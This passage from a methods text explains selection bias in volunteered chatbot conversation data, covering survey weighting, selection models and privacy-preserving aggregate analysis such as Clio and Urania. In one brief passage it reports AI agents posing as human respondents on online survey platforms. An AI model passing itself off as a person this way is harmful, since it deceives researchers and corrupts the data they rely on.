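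Meta's later Community Alignment dataset has far more participants than PRISM, with about 15,000 people from five countries recruited through the polling company YouGov. Even representative raters can only choose between the answers they see, so their choices reveal little if those answers all express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, therefore tests a way of generating deliberately varied answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the original PRISM data to study how to handle disagreement by training models for individual users instead of looking for one answer that suits everyone.

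But paid participants don't behave like ordinary users. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and about six in ten of their conversations followed a request to discuss values or controversy. These requests also affected how the models ranked. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the ones where people could talk about anything. The models also had instructions to keep their answers to 50 words, so the ratings provide little evidence about long advice or code. And since people sign up to Prolific themselves, even the census-matched samples consist of volunteers.

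The main weakness of recruited participants is that they rarely have much at stake. Someone paid to chat about relationships can judge whether an answer sounds kind, but they won't find out later whether it was good advice. A developer could combine the two sources by having a recruited panel rate new answers to prompts that real users had volunteered. This would reduce the skew toward people who tend to give feedback, but the prompts would still come only from people who agreed to share them, and the raters would have to guess what the original users needed.

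## Correcting the sample with weights, outside data and selection models

A researcher who can't control who shares their conversations can still try to correct the data afterwards, usually by weighting. Weights can correct for differences the researcher can observe, as in the earlier example of phones and computers, but people may also hold conversations back for reasons that aren't in the data.

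To show both situations, we can split the running example's 50,000 emotional conversations by severity. In 10,000 of them, the user is in serious trouble, for example thinking about suicide. The other 40,000 are milder.

| Kind of conversation | Number | Share that users agree to share | Number in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe emotional | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Milder emotional | 40,000 | 5.75% | 2,300 |
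| Other | 950,000 | 10% | 95,000 |

Users still share 5% of emotional conversations overall. But severe cases make up only 0.2% of the volunteered conversations (200 of 97,500), compared with 1% of all conversations.

### Matching known totals

Post-stratification is the simplest kind of weighting. The researcher divides the sample into groups, finds the average in each group, and combines the averages using the groups' true shares of the population:

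estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × group's average in the sample)

Suppose the company reports that 5% of its conversations are emotional. Of the 2,500 volunteered emotional conversations, 8% are severe, and none of the other volunteered conversations are. The estimated share of severe conversations is therefore 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.4%. Counting each emotional conversation 1.95 times and each other conversation 0.975 times gives the same result.

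Weighting by topic doubles the estimate but leaves it at less than half the true figure. It corrects for people's reluctance to share emotional conversations in general, but not for their greater reluctance to share severe ones, because severe and milder conversations get the same weight. Even among emotional conversations, the data are missing not at random. Weighting by severity would solve the problem, but the researcher would need to know how common severe cases are, which is what the study is meant to estimate.

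A related variable can help a little. Suppose half of the severe conversations happen after midnight, compared with a tenth of the milder ones, and the company publishes the number of emotional conversations at each time of day. Weighting by topic and time would raise the estimate from 0.4% to 0.46%. The improvement is small because both kinds of conversation occur at all hours, and within each period people still prefer to share the milder ones.

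*Creating Survey Weights in R Using Census Data* (2022) explains that post-stratification can use only characteristics that are recorded in the sample and known for the population. Adjusting for several characteristics at once also requires the population share of every combination, such as emotional conversations held on phones in Brazil. Companies seldom publish that much detail.

Raking needs only the overall share for each characteristic. Suppose a company reports that 50% of conversations happen on phones and 5% are emotional, but doesn't say how many are both. A sample of 1,000 has 200 phone conversations, 10 of them emotional, and 800 computer conversations, 16 of them emotional. The researcher first counts each phone conversation 2.5 times and each computer conversation 0.625 times, so each device makes up half of the weighted sample. This brings the emotional share to 3.5%. Next,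 the researcher raises the weights of emotional conversations until their share is 5%. This pushes the phone share slightly too high, to 50.3%, so the researcher repeats both adjustments until both shares match the company's figures.

Raking assumes that a conversation's topic affects people's willingness to share it in the same way on every device. If people mainly hold back emotional conversations they had on their phones, the weighted sample can match the totals for topic and device and still contain too few emotional phone conversations and too many emotional computer ones.

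### Estimating the chance of inclusion

Inverse-propensity weighting starts from each conversation's chance of being in the data, its propensity. A conversation with a 2% chance stands for 50 conversations, and one with a 10% chance stands for ten:

estimate = sum of (value ÷ chance of inclusion) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ chance of inclusion)

Both sums cover the volunteered conversations. In this example, the value is 1 for a severe case and 0 otherwise. With the true chances of being volunteered, the 200 severe conversations represent 10,000, the 2,300 milder ones represent 40,000 and the rest represent 950,000, so the estimate is 10,000 out of 1,000,000, or exactly 1%.

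In a volunteer sample, nobody knows each person's true chance of being included, so researchers estimate it with a reference sample, a smaller random sample from the target population. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) did this at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* They combined the volunteer and reference records in one file and trained a model to predict which source each record came from. They then weighted each volunteer by the estimated probability that the record came from the reference data, divided by the estimated probability that it came from the volunteers.

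Suppose our researcher has a reference sample of 10,000 conversations, of which 500 are emotional. The volunteered data contains 2,500 emotional conversations, so each gets a weight of 500 ÷ 2,500, or 0.2. Each of the 95,000 other volunteered conversations gets a weight of 9,500 ÷ 95,000, or 0.1. An emotional conversation now counts twice as much as any other, and the estimated share of severe cases is 0.4% again.

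The result is the same as with post-stratification because the model uses only the topic. It could also use length, language and time of day, even if no one has published totals for them. If the reference sample recorded severity too, the model could correct the whole error, but then the researcher could just count the severe cases in the reference sample.

Statisticians call these methods quasi-randomization because they treat volunteering as if it were random selection with unknown probabilities. *Comparison of Recent Techniques of Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples* (Gershunskaya, Beresovsky and Savitsky, 2025) compares several recent versions. All such methods have trouble with a kind of conversation that nobody shares, because there are no records of it to weight.

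### Modeling the outcome as well

Post-stratification is difficult when there are many groups. Thirty topics, 30 countries, 20 languages and two kinds of device make 36,000 combinations, with an average of fewer than three volunteered conversations in each. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, addresses this by predicting the rate of severe cases in every group from its topic, country, language and device. In a group with thousands of conversations, the prediction stays close to the group's own average. In a group with only two, it depends mostly on similar groups, such as the same topic in other countries. The researcher then uses these predictions in place of the group averages in the post-stratification formula.

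MRP therefore solves the problem of having little data in some groups, but it still requires the population share of each of the 36,000 groups. It also assumes that volunteers resemble the non-volunteers in their group.

Doubly robust estimation combines a prediction model with inverse-propensity weights:

estimate = average prediction for the population + weighted average of (actual value − prediction) among volunteers

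Suppose a model predicts that 6% of emotional conversations are severe, which gives an average prediction of 0.3% for the population. The actual rate among the volunteers is 8%, two points higher. Emotional conversations carry 5% of the total weight, so the second term adds 0.1 points, for an estimate of 0.4%. If the model had predicted 8%, its errors would have averaged zero within each topic, and the estimate would have been 0.4% even with the wrong weights for topics. The method gives the right answer if either the model or the weights are right. In this example neither is, because both rely on the assumption that severe conversations are as common among the emotional conversations people share as among those they don't.

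### What chatbot datasets record

| Method | What it needs to know about the target population | Availability for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Share of every combination of characteristics | Usually one characteristic at a time |
| Raking | Total for each characteristic | Some published totals, mainly for topics |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | A random reference sample with the same variables | Companies can draw one; outsiders generally can't |
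| MRP | Share of every combination of characteristics | As for post-stratification |
| Doubly robust estimation | A reference sample, or equally detailed totals | As for inverse-propensity weighting |

WildChat's records include a hashed IP address and a location, but not the user's age, gender or education. A researcher can therefore give each address equal weight, or make the mix of countries match ChatGPT's, but can't check whether WildChat's users in Brazil are younger than ChatGPT's users there. WildChat also has many users in Russia and China, and ChatGPT may have no comparable users to weight them to.

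Studies that survey their participants, such as the Character.AI and PRISM studies, have better information. But census figures describe all adults, and the right target for a chatbot study is usually the chatbot's users. An outsider could estimate those users' characteristics with a random survey of the public. The survey could probably measure ChatGPT users' ages, but it would be a poor guide to how many discuss suicide. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, warn that even panels recruited at random may not suit questions about sensitive or rare behavior.

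### How well weighting has worked in surveys

Opinion polls provide the best evidence on weighting volunteers, because researchers can often measure the polls' errors against government statistics. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy used more than 30,000 interviews from three companies' online opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. They compared the answers with 24 benchmarks, mostly from large federal surveys, on subjects such as voting, smoking and family life.

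They tried raking, propensity weighting and matching, separately and in combination. Matching pairs each person in a representative target sample with the most similar volunteer and discards the rest. They applied each method with two sets of variables. One had only age, sex, education, race and region, and the other added party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

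| Adjustment | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and politics | 6.3 |
| Best method on demographics and politics | 6.0 |

The best method removed only about 30% of the error. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method, especially when the variables were related to the question. For questions about political engagement, such as voting, the average error was 22.3 points without weights. Demographic weights reduced it by 2.9 points, and weights that also used political variables reduced it by 11.7. For questions about personal finance, adding political variables made the results slightly worse.

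A larger sample didn't reduce the average error either. With raking on both sets of variables, the average error stayed at 6.3 points as the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews, while the average margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5.

*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a reply to the Pew study, agrees with most of this but defends complex methods because they let researchers adjust for more variables. Mercer and colleagues didn't test multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which needs a separate model for every survey question.

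*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, 2015) describes the best-known example of MRP working well, a poll of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. About 350,000 people took part, and 93% of them were men. The raw answers pointed to a large victory for Mitt Romney. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the previous election. After adjustment with MRP, their estimates were close to the averages of conventional polls and to the actual result, a win for Barack Obama.

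The Xbox poll could adjust its sample using people's 2008 votes, which strongly predicted their 2012 votes. Exit polls showed how those past votes were distributed across the electorate. Chatbot studies lack equivalent information, such as how many of a company's users had talked about suicide the year before.

Yang and colleagues show how much adjusting for such a variable can reduce error. The Facebook survey underestimated how many Americans were unwilling to be vaccinated against COVID-19, with a typical error of 13 points. The researchers used the official number of people already vaccinated as auxiliary data. Vaccination status was strongly related to willingness in another survey. The adjustment reduced the typical error to 1 point and raised the median effective sample size from 13 to 7,896. Some of that improvement may come from how it was measured, because there was no official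 figure for unwillingness and the researchers had adjusted their benchmark with the same vaccination data.

With weaker weighting variables, weights may not correct even the characteristics they target. In the Indian edition of the Facebook survey, 84% of respondents were men. Weighting reduced this to 66%, but the true share was 52%. The weights did not account for education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of the population.

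The US Household Pulse survey overestimated vaccination even though its weights matched the population on education. Bradley and colleagues report that the weights raised the share of people with no more than a high-school education from 14% to the correct 39%. The weighting also increased the variance of the estimates by a factor of four to five, because counting a few people many times made the estimates depend heavily on them. As a result, the survey's 75,000 respondents gave estimates with about as much random error as roughly 16,000 equally weighted respondents would have.

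After weighting, an opt-in sample can be less accurate overall than a probability-based one but more accurate on a particular question. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples from 2021 with three panels recruited from random addresses. Pew's slides list 12 weighting variables for all six samples, including volunteering, internet use and religion. After weighting, the opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average and the address-based panels by 2.6. However, the address-based panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples were within 1 point.

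In Slovenia, an opt-in panel did almost as well as a randomly recruited one. Vehovar and Čehovin (2026), in *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, compared the two panels with official surveys and other high-quality surveys. After weighting, the median relative bias (the error divided by the benchmark) was 16% for the opt-in panel and 14% for the random one. They calculated the same measure from Pew's data and got 29% for opt-in panels and 12% for random ones. The Slovenian opt-in panel may have been unusually good, so a method that works for one group of volunteers may not work for another.

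Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025) examined whether opt-in surveys are better at measuring relationships between variables than single percentages. They found smaller differences in accuracy between opt-in and random surveys for relationships, though the results depended on the variables. Adjustment "somewhat improved" the opt-in surveys. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, lists eight studies, including this one, in which adjustments didn't consistently improve accuracy. (Langer is a pollster and a critic of opt-in panels, but Pew's results support the point.)

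### False answers

Weighting assumes that the answers are correct. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making opt-in surveys more representative rely on this assumption, even though these surveys contain a significant amount of incorrect data.

Some people on opt-in panels click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the payment. In Pew's 2021 comparison, 8% of adults in the opt-in samples answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the randomly recruited panels. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes another test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In a separate opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew repeated the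 question with a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

Weighting can increase the error from false answers. If a sample has too few Hispanic people, weighting gives more weight to everyone who said they were Hispanic, including those who lied about it to qualify for the survey. Among respondents who said they were Hispanic, 24% claimed to have a submarine license.

False answers can also create an apparent trend. A 2024 survey by the polling company YouGov appeared to show that monthly churchgoing in Britain had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%, particularly among young people. The British Social Attitudes survey, as cited by Pew Research Center, had found that the share of young adults who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8% to 6%. YouGov acknowledged in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that the groups the study had emphasized contained fraudulent respondents.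 The Bible Society, which had commissioned the YouGov study, retracted it in March 2026.

AI makes such fraud easier. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests meant to detect AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

Volunteered conversations can also include fake records. WildChat contains huge numbers of messages that programs evidently sent, and weighting by topic or country would treat them as if people had sent them. Paid donation could attract fraud too, since a chatbot can write a plausible chat history in seconds. Researchers should therefore remove fake records before calculating weights, and check the groups with the largest weights most carefully.

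### Weighting to published topic totals

Researchers outside the companies can use the topic shares that companies publish from their own records as auxiliary data. They sort public conversations into the same topics and weight them so that the shares match. For example, to match OpenAI's figures for mid-2025, a researcher would give each writing message in *ShareChat*'s ChatGPT links a weight of about 2.3 and each message seeking information a weight of about 0.7.

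Weighting corrects errors that come only from the mix of topics. In the earlier comparison of two models, if the researcher weighted the volunteered conversations so that 5% were emotional, Model B would correctly rank ahead of Model A.

Weighting can't change what the conversations within a topic are like. To make the Australian WildChat data match OpenAI's figures, a researcher would give each self-expression conversation a weight of about 0.45. If many of those conversations came from the gaming chatbot that sends emojis, the weighted data would have the right share of self-expression, but much of it would still be emojis. The weighted data would also have the same gaps as OpenAI's figures, such as the missing users who had opted out of training.

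Weighting can make an estimate less accurate if the researcher and the company define a category differently. Suppose our researcher's broad definition of emotional conversations covers 5% of the population, but the company publishes a total only for relationships and personal reflection, which is 1.9%. Weighting the broad category to the narrow total gives an estimate of 8% × 1.9%, or 0.15% severe cases, which is further from the truth than the unweighted 0.2%. If the company's category were wider than the researcher's and made up 10% of conversations, the estimate would be 0.8%, which is closer to the true 1% only because one error happens to offset another.

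Using the company's classifier on the public data would avoid the mismatch, but labeling errors would still weaken the correction. If the classifier wrongly labeled 2.5% of non-emotional conversations as emotional, as in the earlier example, the company would report that 7.4% of conversations were emotional. In the volunteered data, the classifier would label 4,875 conversations as emotional, of which 200 (4.1%) would be severe. The weighted estimate would be 0.3% instead of 0.4%.

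The sample and the outside totals also have to match in unit and period. OpenAI's study took one message from each conversation, so weighting every message in *ShareChat* to the study's totals gives long conversations too much influence. Weighting WildChat's 2023 conversations to totals from 2025 would correct for both selection and two years of changing habits, and the researcher couldn't tell the two apart.

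### Modeling the decision to share

If consent depends on the outcome itself, a researcher can try to model that dependence. The standard method, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, uses two equations. The first describes each person's inclination to take part as a sum of recorded and unrecorded influences, and people take part if the sum is high enough. The second describes the outcome, such as well-being, also as a sum of recorded and unrecorded influences. The model assumes that the unrecorded influences in each equation follow a bell curve and may be correlated with those in the other.

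Suppose the unrecorded reasons that lead people to donate their chats go along with lower well-being. Donors will then be less happy than other people with the same recorded characteristics, by an amount that the model can calculate:

average error among donors = correlation × standard deviation of the outcome's unrecorded part × λ

The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is the average of the unrecorded inclination among those who donate. It is large when few people donate, because only unusually willing people do. Among people with given characteristics, λ is 1.37 if 21% donate and 0.20 if 90% do. With a correlation of −0.3, donors' well-being would be too low by 0.41 standard deviations at the 21% rate and 0.06 at the 90% rate. The researcher estimates λ for each donor from the first equation and adds it to the second equation as an extra variable, which separates the effect of selection from the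 effects of characteristics such as age and gender.

For this to work reliably, something has to affect whether people donate without affecting the outcome in any other way. A randomly chosen payment would do. If some people were offered $5 and others $20, those who donated for $5 would on average be more inclined to donate than those who donated for $20. If they were also less happy on average, that would be evidence of selection. Without such a variable, λ depends only on characteristics that are already in the outcome equation. Separating selection from the direct effects of those characteristics then depends entirely on the assumption that the bell curve has exactly the right shape.

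The Character.AI study had no variable that predicted donation but was otherwise unrelated to well-being. Zhang and colleagues included every characteristic they used to predict donation in their equation for well-being too, and they offered everyone the same $20, so the payment could not serve as that variable. Computer use might have been a candidate because donating required a browser extension, but people who only use Character.AI on phones may also differ in well-being.

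The results look like those of a model that can't easily separate the two effects. The analysis of chats used 237 donors instead of the full 1,131 participants, which alone should make the confidence intervals about 2.2 times as wide. The interval for intensity of use, which was not in the donation equation, was 2.4 times as wide as in the main survey analysis. The interval for being single, which was in the donation equation, was 4.7 times as wide, and the interval for the intercept was almost 12 times as wide. The main finding doesn't depend on this correction, because companionship use was also associated with lower well-being in the survey answers, which came from both donors and non-donors.

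### Asking again and varying the request

New data about the people who declined are worth more than a cleverer model. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to get them for mail surveys: choose a random sample of the people who didn't reply and send interviewers to them. The answers from this group then stand for everyone who didn't reply:

estimate = share who agreed × their average + share who declined × average in the follow-up

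In the running example, users withheld 902,500 conversations, of which 9,800, or 1.09%, were severe. Suppose a researcher picks 10,000 of these at random and can find out whether each was severe. The estimate for all conversations would be 0.0975 × 0.2% + 0.9025 × 1.09%, or 1.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The researcher would learn more about severe cases from these 10,000 conversations than from the 97,500 volunteered ones.

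The follow-up has to ask decliners for something less intrusive than the conversations they refused to share. It could use software on the participant's own device, as Boeschoten and colleagues suggested for photographs, and ask decliners to send only a yes or no for each selected conversation.

Some people would refuse the follow-up too. If users agreed to it for 60% of the ordinary and milder conversations but only 30% of the severe ones, the estimate would be about 0.5%. That is better than the raw 0.2% and slightly better than weighting by topic, but still only half the true figure. A high response rate therefore matters more than a large follow-up sample, so a researcher with a fixed budget should approach fewer decliners and put more effort into each.

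A company can also test for selection by randomly varying how it asks users to share conversations. Suppose it offers a randomly chosen half of its users a small credit for sharing past conversations and the other half nothing. Each half has 5,000 severe and 20,000 milder emotional conversations. Without the credit, users share 100 severe and 1,150 milder ones, so 8% of the shared emotional conversations are severe. With the credit, they share 300 and 2,300, so 11.5% are severe. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference must come from who agreed and what they shared, apart from sampling error. The conversations should date from before the offer, because people might otherwise write differently to earn the credit.

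The experiment shows that there is selection, and here it suggests that the true share is higher than 8%, but it doesn't show how much higher. Users shared 5% of their emotional conversations without the credit and 10.4% with it. If the researcher extended a straight line through the two results to a sharing rate of 100%, the estimate would be about 70% severe, when the truth is 20%. A Heckman model would use a curve instead of a line, but its shape would again come from the assumption about bell curves.

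Finding no difference wouldn't prove the data are unbiased, either. If the credit doubled the sharing of both severe and milder conversations, both halves would give the same wrong figure, 8%. The best design would combine the two ideas by randomly assigning people one of several requests, including one that persuades nearly everybody to share.

### Giving a range instead of a single figure

When no follow-up is possible, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest values the true figure could take. Without any assumptions about the 902,500 missing conversations, anywhere from none to all of them could be severe cases. The true share therefore lies between 200 and 902,700 in a million, or between 0.02% and about 90%.

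Outside data can narrow this range, which is too wide to be of much use. If the researcher knows that 5% of conversations are emotional, at most 47,500 of the missing ones can be severe, and the upper limit falls to 4.8%. This calculation requires no assumption about why people declined.

To narrow the range further, the researcher has to assume something about consent. Let *r* be the willingness to share severe conversations relative to milder ones, so that *r* = 0.5 means people share severe conversations half as readily. Then:

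severe share = 5% × (200 ÷ *r*) ÷ (200 ÷ *r* + 2,300)

| Relative willingness, *r* | Estimated severe share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.35 (the true value) | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.3% |

If people share severe conversations at least a quarter as readily as other conversations, but no more readily, the true share of severe conversations is between 0.4% and 1.3%. Random error in the 200 severe cases widens this range slightly, to about 0.35% to 1.4%. Weighting by topic gives only the lowest figure in the table, because it in effect assumes that *r* is 1.

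The range is only as reliable as the limits on *r*. The English trial of angina patients makes it plausible that people in trouble are strongly reluctant to share, but the Character.AI study suggests that they may instead be more willing. If users were twice as willing to share severe conversations as milder ones, the true share would be only 0.2%.

Whether a range this wide is good enough depends on the decision. If a company would add crisis support for any share above 0.3%, a range of 0.35% to 1.4% is precise enough to decide. If the threshold were 0.8%, the company would need to follow up with some of the people who declined.

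## Analyzing conversations without reading them

A chatbot company often already stores the conversations that users decline to share, so it doesn't need to follow up with those users. If software sorted all the conversations into categories and researchers saw only the totals, they wouldn't read anything a user wanted to keep private. A man who would never let a stranger read about his affair might not mind being one of 40,000 people counted under "relationship advice". This kind of aggregate analysis could avoid much of the selection bias in volunteered data.

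In the running example, counting all million conversations would give the true share of emotional ones, 5%, instead of the 2.56% found among volunteers, no matter who declined or why. This works only if the company includes conversations from people who declined and the software categorizes them correctly.

### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the system of the same name, which Anthropic uses for this purpose and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Suppose a woman tells Claude that she has multiple sclerosis and asks how to break the news to her boss at a small bakery in Ohio. A small Claude model first reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. It might write, "The user asked how to tell an employer about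 a chronic illness."

Next, Clio groups similar descriptions. Another model converts each description into a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then chooses a set of center points, assigns each description to the nearest one, and moves each center to the average of its descriptions. It repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

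Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, so an analyst never sees a topic that only one user brings up, however often. For each remaining group, a larger Claude model receives a sample of 50 descriptions from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and a short summary. A model then checks the summaries, and Clio deletes any group whose summary contains private information. The analyst might see a group named "Advise on disclosing health conditions at work" and its size, but not details from a single conversation, such as the mention of a bakery.

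To test these protections, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations at each stage. About 10% of the original conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organization. The figure fell to about 1.5% for the descriptions and to zero for the group summaries. The model rated 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic. It assigned 84% correctly in a similar set on harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, though some of those conversations were of poorer quality.

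An accuracy of 94% gives better estimates of the shares of large topics than of small ones. Suppose the 6% of conversations that are misclassified are spread evenly over the 19 wrong topics. For a topic with a true share of 10%, the estimate would be 9.7%, but for one with a true share of 1%, it would be about 1.25%, which is a quarter too high.

Staff did have to read some conversations to check the descriptions. They compared 200 conversations with Clio's descriptions, and among the 100 chosen at random, 93% of the descriptions were accurate. The main problem was that descriptions of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests.

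Clio's first large study largely avoided the selection bias of volunteered conversations. It used a random sample of a million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans in October 2024. Anthropic did not train on chats by default then, so almost no one in the sample had agreed to training. Tamkin and colleagues relied instead on Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company analyze aggregated and anonymized conversations. They left out business customers.

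The Clio paper also applies the tool to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in all three sources, but the other common uses differed. WildChat had many requests for image-generator prompts, and LMSYS had many attempts to test what a model could or would do. In this comparison, the volunteered data reflected the demand for coding fairly well but was a poor guide to almost all other uses.

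### Urania and differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions such as "leave out names", and nobody can prove that they always will. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, replaced these informal protections with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result.

Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A system has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every possible set of results:

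probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

The rule has to hold in both directions. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn from the results about whether a conversation was in the data. If ε and δ (delta) are both 0, the extra conversation makes no difference. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, the conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, so a statement with a 1% chance of appearing in the report without the woman's conversation would have at most a 2.7% chance with it. Researchers usually set δ, a small extra allowance, far below 1 divided by the number of records.

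For a simple count, a company can meet this standard by adding random noise. Suppose the probability of adding the number *n* is proportional to e^(−ε|*n*|), where |*n*| is *n* without its sign. One extra conversation raises the true count by 1, so the noise must be 1 lower to produce the same published figure, and the probability of that figure changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, a company that counted 50,000 emotional conversations would publish a number between 49,997 and 50,003 about 97% of the time.

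Privacy therefore costs almost nothing when a company only wants to count a large category. Discovering topics that nobody listed in advance is harder, and Urania spreads its protection over several steps:

1. A model describes each conversation, and another converts the description into numbers, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the group centers. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest center but never publishes the assignments.
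3. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that seem too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A model writes the group's summary from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step never receives a conversation, so it can't copy anything from one, even if every model in the system fails to follow its privacy instructions.

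Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared it with a simplified version of Clio that they built. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The total ε below is the sum of the values for grouping and keywords, plus 1 for the group sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

| Setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
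| No privacy limit | – | – | – | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 with very weak privacy protection to 300 with strong protection. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the private version of k-means, which produced fewer useful centers as the privacy limit tightened and placed some centers far from any conversation.

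Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak privacy guarantee. With a total ε of 5, one conversation could make a result up to 148 times as likely, and with 17, up to about 24 million times. These are worst cases, and the real risk may be much smaller. But a company that wanted a strong guarantee would have lost nearly all the detail in this test. It would probably lose less with more data, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations.

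The topics may not be lost at random. Between the two weakest settings, the number of groups fell by 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but can't tell which. If the method mostly loses conversations about unusual personal problems, it would recreate the bias that aggregate analysis is supposed to remove.

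An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, but both systems' summaries scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If the woman with multiple sclerosis has ten conversations about her illness, the ε for all ten together is 10 instead of 1, so the limit on what they can reveal is ten times as loose. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

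### The ChatGPT study

For OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues chose the categories beforehand. An internal tool, Privacy Filter, removed personal details from each of the 1.1 million sampled messages, and a language model then assigned the message to categories. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, since a request like "10 more" means nothing by itself. The researchers saw only the categories, and the most detailed set had 333 kinds of work activity.

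For part of the study, the researchers wanted to compare people's use of ChatGPT with their jobs and education. An outside company collected job and education data from public sources for about 130,000 users and kept it in a *data clean room*, a secure system in which two organizations can combine their data without seeing each other's records. Six coauthors and then the outside company had to approve each analysis. The researchers could see results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the data had included 99 anesthesiologists, the researchers could have learned about them only as part of a larger group, such as medical professionals.

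With these protections, OpenAI could have counted people who wouldn't have shared a transcript. But the study left out users who had opted out of training, along with minors, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. Some of these exclusions had practical reasons. For example, messages from logged-out users were available only from March 2025. But the same software could have sorted the opted-out users' messages without anyone reading them.

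Some of the study's figures nevertheless cover all users. Chatterji and colleagues report an exact total of 2,627 million messages a day on all consumer plans in June 2025, and estimate from the restricted sample that 27% of them, or 716 million, concerned work. If the excluded users and conversations accounted for 20% of all messages, and 40% of those concerned work, the true number would be about 783 million. The estimate may well be close, but it assumes that people who turn off training use ChatGPT for work about as much as everyone else. They may use it more, since people who handle confidential documents at work have a good reason to turn off training.

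### Who is counted at Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's recent studies differ in whom they include. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside groups study its data through Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from the Claude app, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 250,000 from Claude Code.

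According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), all the conversations came from the Free, Pro and Max plans. For METR's sample, which came from Claude Code, the company included only users who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. The appendix gives no such condition for the Stanford and Oxford samples, which came from the app. This suggests that they included people who had turned training off, and so avoided this source of selection bias. METR is studying how much time AI saves programmers, and programmers protecting an employer's code may be especially likely to refuse training.

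Anthropic's own reports use the same system. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

At Microsoft, Hicke and Tomlinson started from all Bing Copilot conversations in the English interface over nine months of 2024, except those that probably came from bots. Software removed personal details such as email addresses, and the researchers published only figures that covered more than 200 users. Their description of the data doesn't mention excluding people who had refused to let their conversations be used for training. In this respect, their sample is broader than OpenAI's, but it doesn't show whom Microsoft includes in its newer reports.

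### Rare needs disappear

Aggregate analysis replaces some of the selection by users with selection by the software. If a company publishes only groups of at least 50 conversations, a need that appears in 30 is left out of the results. In a sample of 250,000, those 30 are 0.012% of conversations. If the chatbot had 100 million conversations a month, about 12,000 of them would concern a need that researchers never saw.

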